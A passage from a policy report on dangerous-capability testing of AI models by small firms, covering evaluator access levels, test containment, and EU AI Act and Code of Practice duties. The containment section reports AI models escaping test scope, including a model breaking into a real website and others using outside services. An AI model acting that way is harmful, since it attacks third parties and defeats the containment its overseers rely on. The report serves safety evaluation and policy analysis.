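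Money would not remove the delay either. The last session took place in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026. Firm B updates its model every two months, so it would have released three new versions in that time. It could cite the published trial if its own model were no stronger than those of mid-2025, but this would be weak reassurance because the estimate has a wide range. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results as a worst case, since better tools and more practised users could change the results.

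### How much access a tester gets

Even skilled testers can get misleading results if they can access only the public version of a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for outside evaluators, each including everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
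|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers before release, including a version that does not refuse; filters off; the model's written reasoning; versions from earlier in training | Topics in the training data, the standing instructions, a list of safeguards and data on how well they work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Unfiltered fine-tuning; control over how the model picks its words; the probability of each word; the filters' responses | Tool settings and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 business days |
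| AL3 | The model's internal activity; fine-tuning towards a goal the tester defines; direct access to the filters | A breakdown of the training data, the scaffold's design and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice: "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. The Code doesn't specify the access each standard requires, so other readers could match them differently. Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could readily provide AL2 access, but they found no case of an outside evaluator getting AL3's full internal access to a closed model.

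Deeper access can make tests cheaper and more accurate. With AL1, a tester who wants to know how often a model gives a certain answer has to ask the same question many times and count the answers. With AL2, the tester can read the probabilities directly and needs fewer samples. This helps most with short questions and probably saves less on a 32-step attack, where the outcome depends on thousands of choices and on how the target network responds. Fine-tuning also helps testers find abilities that the developer has trained the model to hide.

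Firm A, which builds its product on another company's API, normally gets less than AL1. It can test the model only after release, with refusals and filters in place, so a low score on a biology test may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. Request limits may also prevent the firm from running the test enough times to get a reliable result. Some suppliers sell fine-tuning through an API, which provides one part of AL2 but not necessarily the unfiltered version that testers need.

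Firm A can still test its own product, including the tools and data it has added, but it has to rely on whatever its supplier publishes about the underlying model. If Firm A's scaffold makes the model better at something dangerous, the supplier's published results may not reflect this, because the supplier may never have tested the two together.

Firm B has much deeper access because the model's parameters are on its own machines. It can examine the model's internal activity, retrain it and remove its refusals without asking anyone. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on two H100 chips, which cost about $5 an hour to rent at the rate used earlier. Firm B may lack the information that goes with AL3, such as the contents of the original training data and the original developer's test results. Even so, it has deeper access to its model than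 professional evaluators usually get to a closed one.

Firm C, which trains its own model, has all of this information, but would find it harder to have an outsider check the work. Charnock and colleagues note that developers need staff time and experience to set up secure access, and even frontier companies may be short of both. Firm C would have to build a special connection with the filters off, negotiate confidentiality terms and appoint someone to deal with the evaluator.

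Established evaluators do not always get the access they want either. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed a four-month pilot with Apollo Research, an external evaluator. Apollo said this might leave it unable to determine whether the models could act against their users.

Politics can also restrict access to models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph story carried in The Straits Times, reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with AISI before release, but had reversed that request by 11 October. If a government institute with a £60 million budget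 can lose access this way, a small firm has little chance of compelling a supplier to provide it.

### Keeping a dangerous test contained

Anyone testing a model's hacking ability has to make sure the model can reach only the practice targets. In the summer of 2026, several of the best-equipped testers failed to do this. OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside partners, AISI and Irregular, in addition to the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing.

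AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could work as a real attacker would. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test and used real outside services. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved models from another laboratory. The tests began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and AISI contained the problem within about an hour.

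Irregular meant to keep its exercises offline, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. An OpenAI model then broke into a real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. OpenAI said Irregular had also told other laboratories about related incidents in the same test environment.

Neither case required an exceptionally cunning model. Irregular made the kind of mistake that a small team setting up its first test network could easily make. AISI's case is harder to learn from because AISI had a good reason to allow internet access. Testing on a sealed network is safer, but it gives weaker evidence about what an attacker with a search engine could do.

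A small firm would therefore need a network with no route out, or one closely monitored route, along with passwords that work nowhere else, written limits on what the model may access, and someone on duty who can stop the run. If nobody had been monitoring AISI's data transfers, the activity could have continued for much longer. OpenAI is now reviewing how it handles isolation, monitoring and requests for lower safeguards in outside tests, so evaluators without good security may find it harder to get access.

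Secure testing facilities have no standard public price. Staffing one can be expensive, since METR pays its application-security engineers more than its researchers. A firm could save money by renting an isolated environment from a cloud company, but it would still need someone to configure and monitor it.

### Handling dangerous information

Test materials can be dangerous even when the model stays contained. A good biology test may produce a list of the obstacles a model can help someone overcome. In cybersecurity, Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for tasks based on serious, unpublished software flaws. A leak of such tasks would expose the flaws to attackers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that buying information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that Canal would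 be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten tasks could cost up to $1 million before any testing began.

Charnock and colleagues describe how other industries protect sensitive material with encrypted transfers, expiring accounts, records of who opened which file, background checks, and rooms where people can read documents but not remove them. A 12-person company could adopt the first three quite cheaply. Background checks and separate rooms are more of a burden, and keeping secrets from most of the staff would be difficult when the same few people run the computers, write the code and read the results.

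Staff on AISI's biology team must pass two levels of government security vetting. Applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years for the first level and around ten for the second. This rules out many foreign specialists, whom a start-up could hire more freely.

Biological experiments also require ethical and safety precautions. Hong and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board, trained every participant in laboratory safety and had an advisory board assess the risks of publishing. They also kept the tasks separate and used harmless materials, so that no participant learned a complete dangerous procedure. Few software companies have anyone who knows how to arrange these safeguards.

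### Legal exposure and insurance

If Firm B's model broke into a stranger's website during a test, the firm could face a claim for the damage and perhaps a criminal investigation. A large laboratory can afford lawyers and compensation, but a serious case might put Firm B out of business, even if the firm had run the test in good faith.

Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which legally protect people who do safety research and auditing in good faith. They would protect only those who follow established best practice, so careless testers would remain liable. That condition is fair to the victims of an accident, but a small firm would have to pay for good containment before it could rely on the protection.

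Insurance is uncertain too. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. Until governments do, a firm should not assume that its ordinary business insurance covers a model that escapes from a test. It would have to ask its insurer before testing, and the insurer could raise the premium or refuse cover.

### A shortage of time and testers

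The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example for most tests, which is far longer than some evaluators get. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting much less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits.

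It is hard to tell how common this is. miclchen warns in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, an AI-assisted compilation, that many developers have never disclosed how long their outside testers had, and that access seven days before a launch does not guarantee seven days of testing. Still, a week is too short for much of a rigorous test. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and often find only the obvious problems.

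A small developer controls its own release date, so in principle it could give testers the full four weeks. But the delay might hurt it more than it would hurt Google, because a young company may have no other product to sell in the meantime.

Evaluators also have to keep replacing tests that the newest models have mastered. Irregular released a new cyber benchmark in late June 2026, and other groups were developing their own, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). This affects a small firm less if its model trails the frontier, because a test that is too easy for the best models may still be hard enough for its own. But existing tests won't always work. Cisco had to build an internal benchmark for its open-source security models because it had no better way to measure their abilities.

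Some evaluators are moving towards longer and closer work with each developer. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that a check on the finished model comes too late, because some serious risks arise during training and internal use. It wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. This could produce much better tests, but an evaluator who spends months inside one large laboratory has less time for short jobs elsewhere.

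There is no good public evidence that evaluators turn small clients away. The developers METR names as past partners in its risk assessments are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and Irregular works closely with frontier laboratories and governments. Small firms may be unable to get evaluations from these organisations, or few may have asked. A small firm also could not secure an evaluation by paying METR, which runs mainly on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies.

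## Which small firms does the EU AI Act require to test?

Most small AI firms have no legal duty to test for dangerous capabilities. The EU's AI Act requires this testing only from providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a class meant for the most advanced models. A provider is a firm that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act applies regardless of headcount, so it covers a laboratory with 40 staff if its model is powerful enough. It also covers firms outside the EU that sell to EU customers.

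| Role | Main duties | Dangerous-capability tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Article 55: evaluate and attack the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, on top of the Article 53 duties | Required |
| Provider of any other general-purpose model | Article 53: document the model, inform firms that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data | Not required |
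| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight, and test accuracy, robustness and security | Not required |
| Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions and oversee the system in use | Not required |

Article 55 requires model evaluation with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The current wording is in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The article does not mention pathogens or hacking, but the Code of Practice is more specific. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's signatories must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A provider that refuses to sign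 the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show the AI Office how it does so.

Article 53 requires much less. The provider's technical documentation has to describe how it tested the model and what it found, but the provider can choose the tests. A firm could report scores in mathematics and coding and never ask the model about viruses. A firm that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the parameters doesn't have to write this documentation, although it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

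High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or policing, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. The provider of a CV-screening tool, for example, would check whether it ranks candidates accurately, handles badly formatted CVs and resists instructions that applicants hide in the text. Those checks do not cover whether the underlying model could help someone attack a hospital. A recruitment agency that buys the tool is a deployer, because it uses the system in its work but did not develop it. The rules for high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

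### What makes a model general-purpose

Articles 53 and 55 apply to a firm only if its model can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the rule of thumb that a model meets this condition if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. At the chip prices and speed used earlier, 10^23 FLOP costs about $174,000, so many small firms that train their own models from scratch will pass this first threshold.

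A model trained with less compute than the threshold still counts if it is unusually versatile, and one trained with more does not count if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples of narrow models include ones that transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. By the same reasoning, a biology model that only designs proteins would fall outside both articles, however much compute went into it. This gap matters for small firms because a biotech start-up with such a model might have more reason to test for biological misuse than a firm that makes a general chatbot.

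### The 10^25 threshold

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Firm C's training run is close enough to this threshold that the method of counting FLOP could determine whether the run exceeds it.

Under the guidelines, Firm C has to count all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities. This includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and generating any private synthetic data (training material written by another model). If Firm C generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out failed experiments whose results it discards. It can also leave out evaluations and red-teaming, so extra testing can't push a model over the threshold.

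Any training the provider does after release also counts, because the European Commission treats it as part of the same model's life. If Firm C's main run took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, further training with 4 × 10^23 would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^25. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%, so a firm that estimates 8.5 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.1 × 10^25.

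Firm C must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may learn this before training begins, since a developer has to reserve its chips in advance and can usually calculate the total computing power it will use. EU law eases some of the paperwork for small providers, but Article 55 does not exempt them.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent those requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that the office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria. A firm near the threshold should therefore have a written compute estimate ready.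 If its model was on the market before 2 August 2025, the firm has until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

### Contesting the label

A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model should be exempt from classification as a systemic-risk model, but the provider bears the burden of proof. Its best argument is that the model does not match the most advanced models available, because the Act defines systemic risk by reference to those models' capabilities. The guidelines call for actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advise adding details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools.

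The Commission will not accept the argument that good safeguards make a model harmless, although a provider can use those safeguards to help comply with Article 55.

Firm C would have a reasonable case. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and Firm C's barely does. The standard for "most advanced" also rises as the leading laboratories improve their models, which makes it easier for Firm C to show that it is behind. Gathering the evidence need not cost much apart from legal fees, since running a model once through a set of general benchmarks like Princeton's costs about $4,400.

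The timing is less favourable, because contesting the label does not suspend the duties and the guidelines set no deadline for the Commission's decision. A cautious Firm C would start testing while it waited, and might pay for much of a test programme before learning that it did not need one. If the Commission accepts Firm C's case, the duties end on the day the Commission tells the firm. Firm C would have to notify the Commission again if the facts changed substantially, for instance after a large upgrade.

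### Designation below the threshold

A firm that stays below 10^25 FLOP can still fall under Article 55. The European Commission can designate such a firm's model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In its answers to common questions, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

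The duties start when the provider learns of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. If that fails, it has to wait another six months before asking again. For a start-up with one product, complying with Article 55 for a year could use up a large share of its funding.

Designation does not seem to be the Commission's main concern at present. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal document from early 2026 gave low priority to further rules on the criteria for designating models. The Commission can still use the existing criteria, but a small firm with an unusually capable model will find it hard to predict whether they apply to it.

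### A threshold under pressure

The chairs of the Code's safety chapter drafted it for only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warn that the 10^25 FLOP threshold may soon cover more than just the most advanced models, citing estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years. Firms with far less money and staff would then fall under the same standard.

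The chairs proposed several remedies. The Commission could raise the threshold or use measures other than compute, such as capability. It could create a fast, reliable way to contest the label, which would help Firm C directly. It could also announce that it will enforce Article 55 only for risks specific to the frontier.

As of 30 July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP. The amendments that took effect that summer delayed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and a review of it was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). As of April, however, the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming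 test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported then that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. The July 2025 guidelines also appear to remain the Commission's current interpretation.

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, Firm C would be well below it. Training a model at the new threshold would cost about $170 million in computing, compared with Firm C's $17 million.

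### Firms that modify someone else's model

Firm B used only 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP to fine-tune another developer's model. The Act doesn't specify when fine-tuning makes a firm the provider of a new model, so the Commission's guidelines provide a criterion.

In principle, a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider when its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The practical indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the firm doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not.

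The table applies each version of the test to Firm B.

| What Firm B knows about the original | Threshold for becoming the provider | Multiple of Firm B's fine-tuning | Cost of that much compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 5,000 | $3.6 million |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Nearly 8,000 | $5.8 million |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 79 | $58,000 |

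Firm B is far below all three thresholds, so under this test it does not count as the model's provider and has no duties under Article 53 or 55. It may still have duties as the provider of a product built on the model.

The last row could apply to a somewhat more ambitious small firm, which would become a provider under Article 53 if it spent $58,000 on further training of a model whose original training compute it did not know. The firm can often avoid this by estimating that compute from the model's parameters and training tokens, if the developer has published both. Even as a provider, it would have to document only its own changes and the data it used for them, and would not have to test for dangerous capabilities.

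Those tests become compulsory when a firm makes a large enough change to a model that already has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model has systemic risk too, and the firm must meet all the duties in Article 55. This was unlikely to happen when the Commission wrote the guidelines. In its comments on the draft, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the AI Office assumed no modification of an existing model would have brought a firm into this class. The final guidelines describe the one-third threshold as mainly forward-looking.

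A test based on compute can miss cheap but dangerous changes. Suppose Firm B uses its $730 of computing to remove the model's refusals and teach it virology. The Commission could argue that this significantly changes the model's risk, since compute is only an indicator and the guidelines are not legally binding. On compute alone, though, Firm B would not have to test the model. Nor would the original developer, whose 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP is also below the threshold for systemic risk. Unless the Commission designated the model, the Act would not require anyone to assess how dangerous it had become.

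### Firms that build on someone else's model

Firm A, which builds its product on another company's API, is normally the provider of an AI system. Its supplier is the provider of the model and must do the testing under Article 55. If Firm A's product screens job applicants, the firm will also have the duties for high-risk systems from December 2027. If the product is an ordinary chatbot, the main requirement is to tell people they are talking to a machine.

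Firm A would probably keep this status if it fine-tuned the model through the API. The European Commission decides case by case who has modified a model, and says control of the parameters may be an important factor. The supplier keeps that control when it offers the model through an API.

There is an exception if a supplier outside the EU has clearly prohibited the use of its model on the EU market, and Firm A builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway. The Commission then considers Firm A the provider of the model. If the model has systemic risk, Firm A's 12 people would have to carry out all the Article 55 tests on a model they can reach only through an API, with its refusals still in place. Checking the supplier's terms before launch costs very little by comparison.

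Article 53 of the Act also requires Firm A's supplier to give it enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. Firm A is not entitled to the full results of the supplier's dangerous-capability tests, because the detailed documentation goes to the authorities on request. But Firm A can complain to the AI Office if the supplier fails to meet its obligations.

### Are any small firms in scope now?

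It is unclear whether any SME or small mid-cap currently has a model with systemic risk. CSET gives GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of such models, all from companies well above the small mid-cap limits.

The list of firms that have signed the Code is weak evidence of which small firms must test. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission lists start-ups such as Pleias and Black Forest Labs alongside Google and Microsoft, but does not give their size or show which of them have models with systemic risk. Any provider of a general-purpose model may sign, and those without such models can limit themselves to the Article 53 duties. A better source would be the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date.

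Firm C could exist today if investors paid for its computing, salaries and data without taking control. If tens of new models pass the threshold, as Bertuzzi reported, some may well come from firms of this size.

### Pressure from customers and insurers

A firm with no legal duty to test may still have to if a large customer requires it by contract. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, links the Act to changes in procurement, reasoning that a deployer cannot pass all its compliance risk to a supplier. This is weak evidence of demand for dangerous-capability tests because Mills is writing about high-risk systems. A bank buying a credit-scoring tool, for example, would have more reason to ask about accuracy, bias and security than about dangerous capabilities.

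Customers buying a coding agent with access to their own networks might ask for more testing, since a model that can break into computers is a direct danger to them. They have much less reason to pay for a biology test, because the victims of a biological attack would mostly be other people. Buyers are therefore more likely to push small firms towards cyber testing than biological testing.

Insurers could encourage testing by offering lower premiums to firms that do it. But an insurer that excludes AI risks from its policies, as some want to, has no financial reason to ask whether a firm tested its model.

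## How far does EU law lighten the burden for small firms?

EU law gives small AI firms shorter forms, lower fees, simpler management structures and, in some cases, smaller fines, but almost no relief from dangerous-capability testing. If Firm C, the 200-person developer near the 10^25 FLOP threshold, had a model with systemic risk, it would have to run the same kinds of internal tests as Google. Two provisions of the Code of Practice can excuse a developer from outside testing, and both are open to firms of any size.

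| Relief | Who can use it | What it reduces | Less dangerous-capability testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower fees for outside assessment of high-risk systems | SMEs | Fees | No |
| Simplified technical documents | SMEs and small mid-caps | Paperwork | No |
| Simplified quality management | SMEs without partner or linked firms | Paperwork and internal procedures | No |
| Lower maximum fines | SMEs and, with one exception, small mid-caps | Fines over AI systems, not over models | No |
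| Shorter safety report and simpler governance under the Code | SMEs and small mid-caps | Paperwork and management time | No |
| No qualified outside evaluator found | Any signatory | Outside tests before release | Yes, but internal tests remain |
| Model "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one | Any signatory | Outside tests and some reporting | Yes, but internal tests remain |

### Relief for high-risk systems

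Most of the Act's help for small firms concerns high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 62, governments offer SMEs training, advice and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, while the AI Office provides templates and an information website.

Article 62 also reduces SMEs' fees for conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. This helps only firms that pay an outside body to do the check. According to the European Union's 2026 amending regulation, the only standalone systems such bodies currently deal with are biometric ones. If Firm A sold a CV-screening tool, it would do the check itself and pay no fee.

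Article 63 helps small firms more. It lets SMEs simplify parts of their quality management system, the written procedures by which a provider of a high-risk system makes sure it follows the rules. A firm loses this option if it has a partner or linked enterprise. A start-up in which a car manufacturer holds 30% might still count as an SME but have to set up the full system.

This relief does not make the tests easier for a small firm, even for its high-risk system. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows that a firm using Article 63 must still manage risks, keep logs, report serious incidents and meet the standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 lets a provider scale its quality management to its size, but not make it less rigorous.

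### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, extended some of these benefits to small mid-caps. Lawmakers wanted to reduce the jump in obligations that a growing firm faces when it stops being an SME. The European Commission said its proposal would make the Act easier to comply with for another 8,250 companies.

A small mid-cap can now fill in a simplified form for its technical documents, which outside assessors must accept. Authorities must also consider the firm's economic viability when they set penalties. But only SMEs get lower assessment fees and simplified quality management. The amendment extended simplified quality management to SMEs, as Article 63 had previously covered only microenterprises.

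The Omnibus did not amend Article 55, which imposes the testing duty, or Article 53, which covers general-purpose models without systemic risk, so Firm C gained nothing from it as a model developer. The firm might benefit as a product seller, but only if its product were high-risk or broke the rules.

### Fines on systems and fines on models

For most breaches involving AI systems, the Act's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for an SME. The Omnibus extended the lower maximum to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices such as certain kinds of social scoring.

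This protection does not extend to providers of general-purpose models. The rule for SMEs covers fines "referred to in this Article", meaning Article 99, but fines on these providers come under Article 101. Article 101 sets the maximum at the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover, with no exception for small firms.

Suppose Firm C has a turnover of €20 million and sells a chatbot built on its own model:

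- For a breach involving the chatbot, the maximum fine is 3% of €20 million, or €600,000.
- For a breach involving the model, such as failing to test it under Article 55, the maximum is €15 million.

The second maximum is 25 times the first and equals nine months' turnover. The flat €15 million is the higher figure for any firm with turnover below €500 million. The AI Office could enforce the rules in both cases, since the Omnibus put it in charge of most systems that a developer builds on its own model.

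Firm C would be unlikely to receive the maximum fine for an honest mistake. The Commission can fine a model provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, must keep the fine proportionate, and takes into account commitments the provider has made under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can reduce the fine. Firm C's investors and insurers would still have to allow for a possible €15 million loss.

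If a lower cap limited Firm C's fine to €600,000, skipping the tests might look cheaper than employing a testing team, which costs several hundred thousand euros a year. Lawmakers did not add a cap to Article 101 when they rewrote the fines in Article 99.

### What the Code lets small firms simplify

The Code's concessions to small firms are narrow partly because of Article 56(5), the Act's proportionality clause for codes of practice. The clause requires signatories' reporting commitments and progress indicators to reflect differences in their size and capacity, but it does not mention evaluations.

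Recital (h) of the Code's safety chapter is worded more broadly. In the Future of Life Institute's published copy, it calls for simplified ways for SMEs and small mid-caps to comply, "as proportionate". Its only example is an exemption from some reporting commitments. A recital explains a text's purpose and helps people interpret it, so Firm C could cite this one in a discussion with the AI Office, but could not rely on it to skip a test that the commitments require.

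The chapter's first specific concession lets a small firm reduce the level of detail in its Model Report as far as its size and capacity make necessary. In this document, a developer explains to the AI Office how it tested a model and why it considers the risk acceptable. A full report describes every relevant test, how the testers drew out the model's ability, and how its scores compare with human scores. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

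Firm C could send in a shorter report but would still need to keep full records. The Code requires all signatories, with no exception for small firms, to keep a detailed description of their tests and results for at least 10 years and give it to the AI Office on request.

A small firm can also have a simpler management structure. An SME or small mid-cap can have one board member oversee systemic risk, instead of the board committee a large developer would normally have. The board can also review the firm's risk management itself, without an internal audit department.

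One of these management concessions could affect safety. At a large developer, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. Under the Code, small firms need only assign risk monitoring to at least one executive, which appears to allow the head of product to do it. A company with three executives may have no alternative, but the same person could then be responsible for both launching the model and deciding whether its test results are good enough.

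Firm C might save more through an exemption that does not depend on its size. The Code normally requires developers to protect their models from theft, with measures such as staff background checks, encryption and attacks on their own networks by hired testers. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. Someone who wanted a dangerous model would have little reason to steal Firm C's if they could download a better one. The exemption could spare a firm behind the frontier a large security bill, but the firm would still have to run dangerous-capability tests.

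### When a firm cannot find an outside evaluator

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires qualified outsiders to test the model in addition to the developer's own staff. These outsiders must have expertise in the relevant danger, experience of testing models and good information security, and they must be financially independent of the developer.

A developer can go without evaluators if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, promptly contacts those it identifies, and still fails to appoint one. It then has to explain this in its Model Report. The wording leaves unclear whether this exception covers a firm that finds an available evaluator but can't afford it, which may be the most likely outcome for Firm C.

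A developer excused from outside evaluation also faces a stricter assessment, because it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose Firm C requires its model to solve less than 30% of a set of hacking exercises, and the model scores 24% in the firm's own tests. If an outside evaluator confirmed that score, Firm C might reasonably leave a safety margin of 5 percentage points and release the model. Without confirmation, a margin of 10 points might be more appropriate, and the model would fail. Firm C would save the evaluator's fee but might have to add safeguards or delay the launch. These numbers are invented, since the Code sets no fixed margin.

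Appendix 3.5 adds that small firms "may contact the AI Office, which may provide support or resources". The same offer applies to the duty, which begins after release, to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Neither provision entitles a firm to help or sets a budget or a deadline for a reply.

There appears to be no public account of the AI Office giving a small firm this support. It may have helped firms privately, or there may have been no eligible firm to request it. The office could share some of what its AI safety contractors produce. One part of their work covers the safety of AI agents, according to the European Commission.

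Staffing is a more obvious limit on the help the AI Office can give small firms. The chairs of the safety chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, more than twice its present size. The Omnibus has also given the office more AI systems to supervise. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first version of the Omnibus, estimated that this new work would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could come from elsewhere in the Commission. Helping a start-up find a virologist will have to compete with that work for staff time.

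### The "similarly safe or safer" route

Appendix 2 of the Code offers a more promising way to avoid outside testing. A developer can compare its new model with an older one, called a safe reference model, and argue that the new one adds no significant risk. The comparison works like this:

1. The developer chooses the reference model. It must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, which the AI Office has received. There must also be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.
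2. The developer shows that it knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. It works out how the new model could cause harm, and checks that it foresees no materially different scenario from those for the reference model.
4. It runs light but up-to-date benchmarks on both models. Some measure general ability and others measure the specific danger. The new model must score no higher on any of them, apart from negligible error or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
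5. It checks for any other known difference that could make the new model riskier, such as weaker safeguards.
6. It leaves a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and anything it does not know about the reference model.

The developer does this separately for each danger. Firm C's model might qualify for biology but not for cyberattacks, and the firm would then need outside testers only for cyberattacks. For any danger where the model qualifies, the firm also doesn't have to give evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every danger, the firm no longer has to update the Model Report every six months.

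Firm C would still have to do internal testing, because the Code does not explicitly exempt similarly safe models from the developer's own evaluations. Appendix 2 does mention "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which a firm must complete if the reference model loses its status and the firm cannot find another within six months. Firm C could cite this wording and the recital on proportionate scrutiny to argue for fewer internal tests, but it would face legal risk if the AI Office disagreed.

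#### Which reference model could Firm C use?

A leading laboratory's closed model would be the most convenient choice, because it would probably outscore Firm C's on every benchmark, but Firm C can access it only through an API. The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about a model if it built the model or has everything needed for a full risk assessment, including the parameters. Firm C could try to show in some other way that it knew enough, but it would need the laboratory's cooperation or an exceptionally wide safety margin.

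Firm C's own previous model would meet the knowledge requirement. But developers usually release a new model because it is better than the last one, and a better model is likely to fail the benchmark comparison. This choice would work well for a cheaper or smaller version of a model that Firm C had already assessed in full. The firm therefore saves on the second model, after paying for a complete set of tests on the first.

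Firm C's remaining option is an open-weight model. Like Firm B, it would have the parameters but might lack details of the training data or safeguards, and it would have to widen its safety margin to compensate. If the model came out after July 2025, Firm C would also need evidence that the developer had completed a full assessment and sent its report to the AI Office. Many open-weight developers may have done neither, particularly if their models are below the threshold for systemic risk.

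Open-weight models from before July 2025 avoid that problem, because their release date takes the place of a full assessment. They are therefore the easiest reference models for a newcomer to use, though possibly nobody ever tested them thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. They also become less useful with time. By December 2026 they were at least 17 months old, and a developer using current methods might well produce a stronger model with the same amount of computing.

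#### How light can the benchmarks be?

Suppose Firm C finds a suitable open-weight model and gives both models the same 500 biology questions. The reference model gets 62% right and Firm C's gets 60%. The result looks good for Firm C, but chance could have produced it. If the two results are treated as independent, the approximate 95% range for the true difference is:

difference ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

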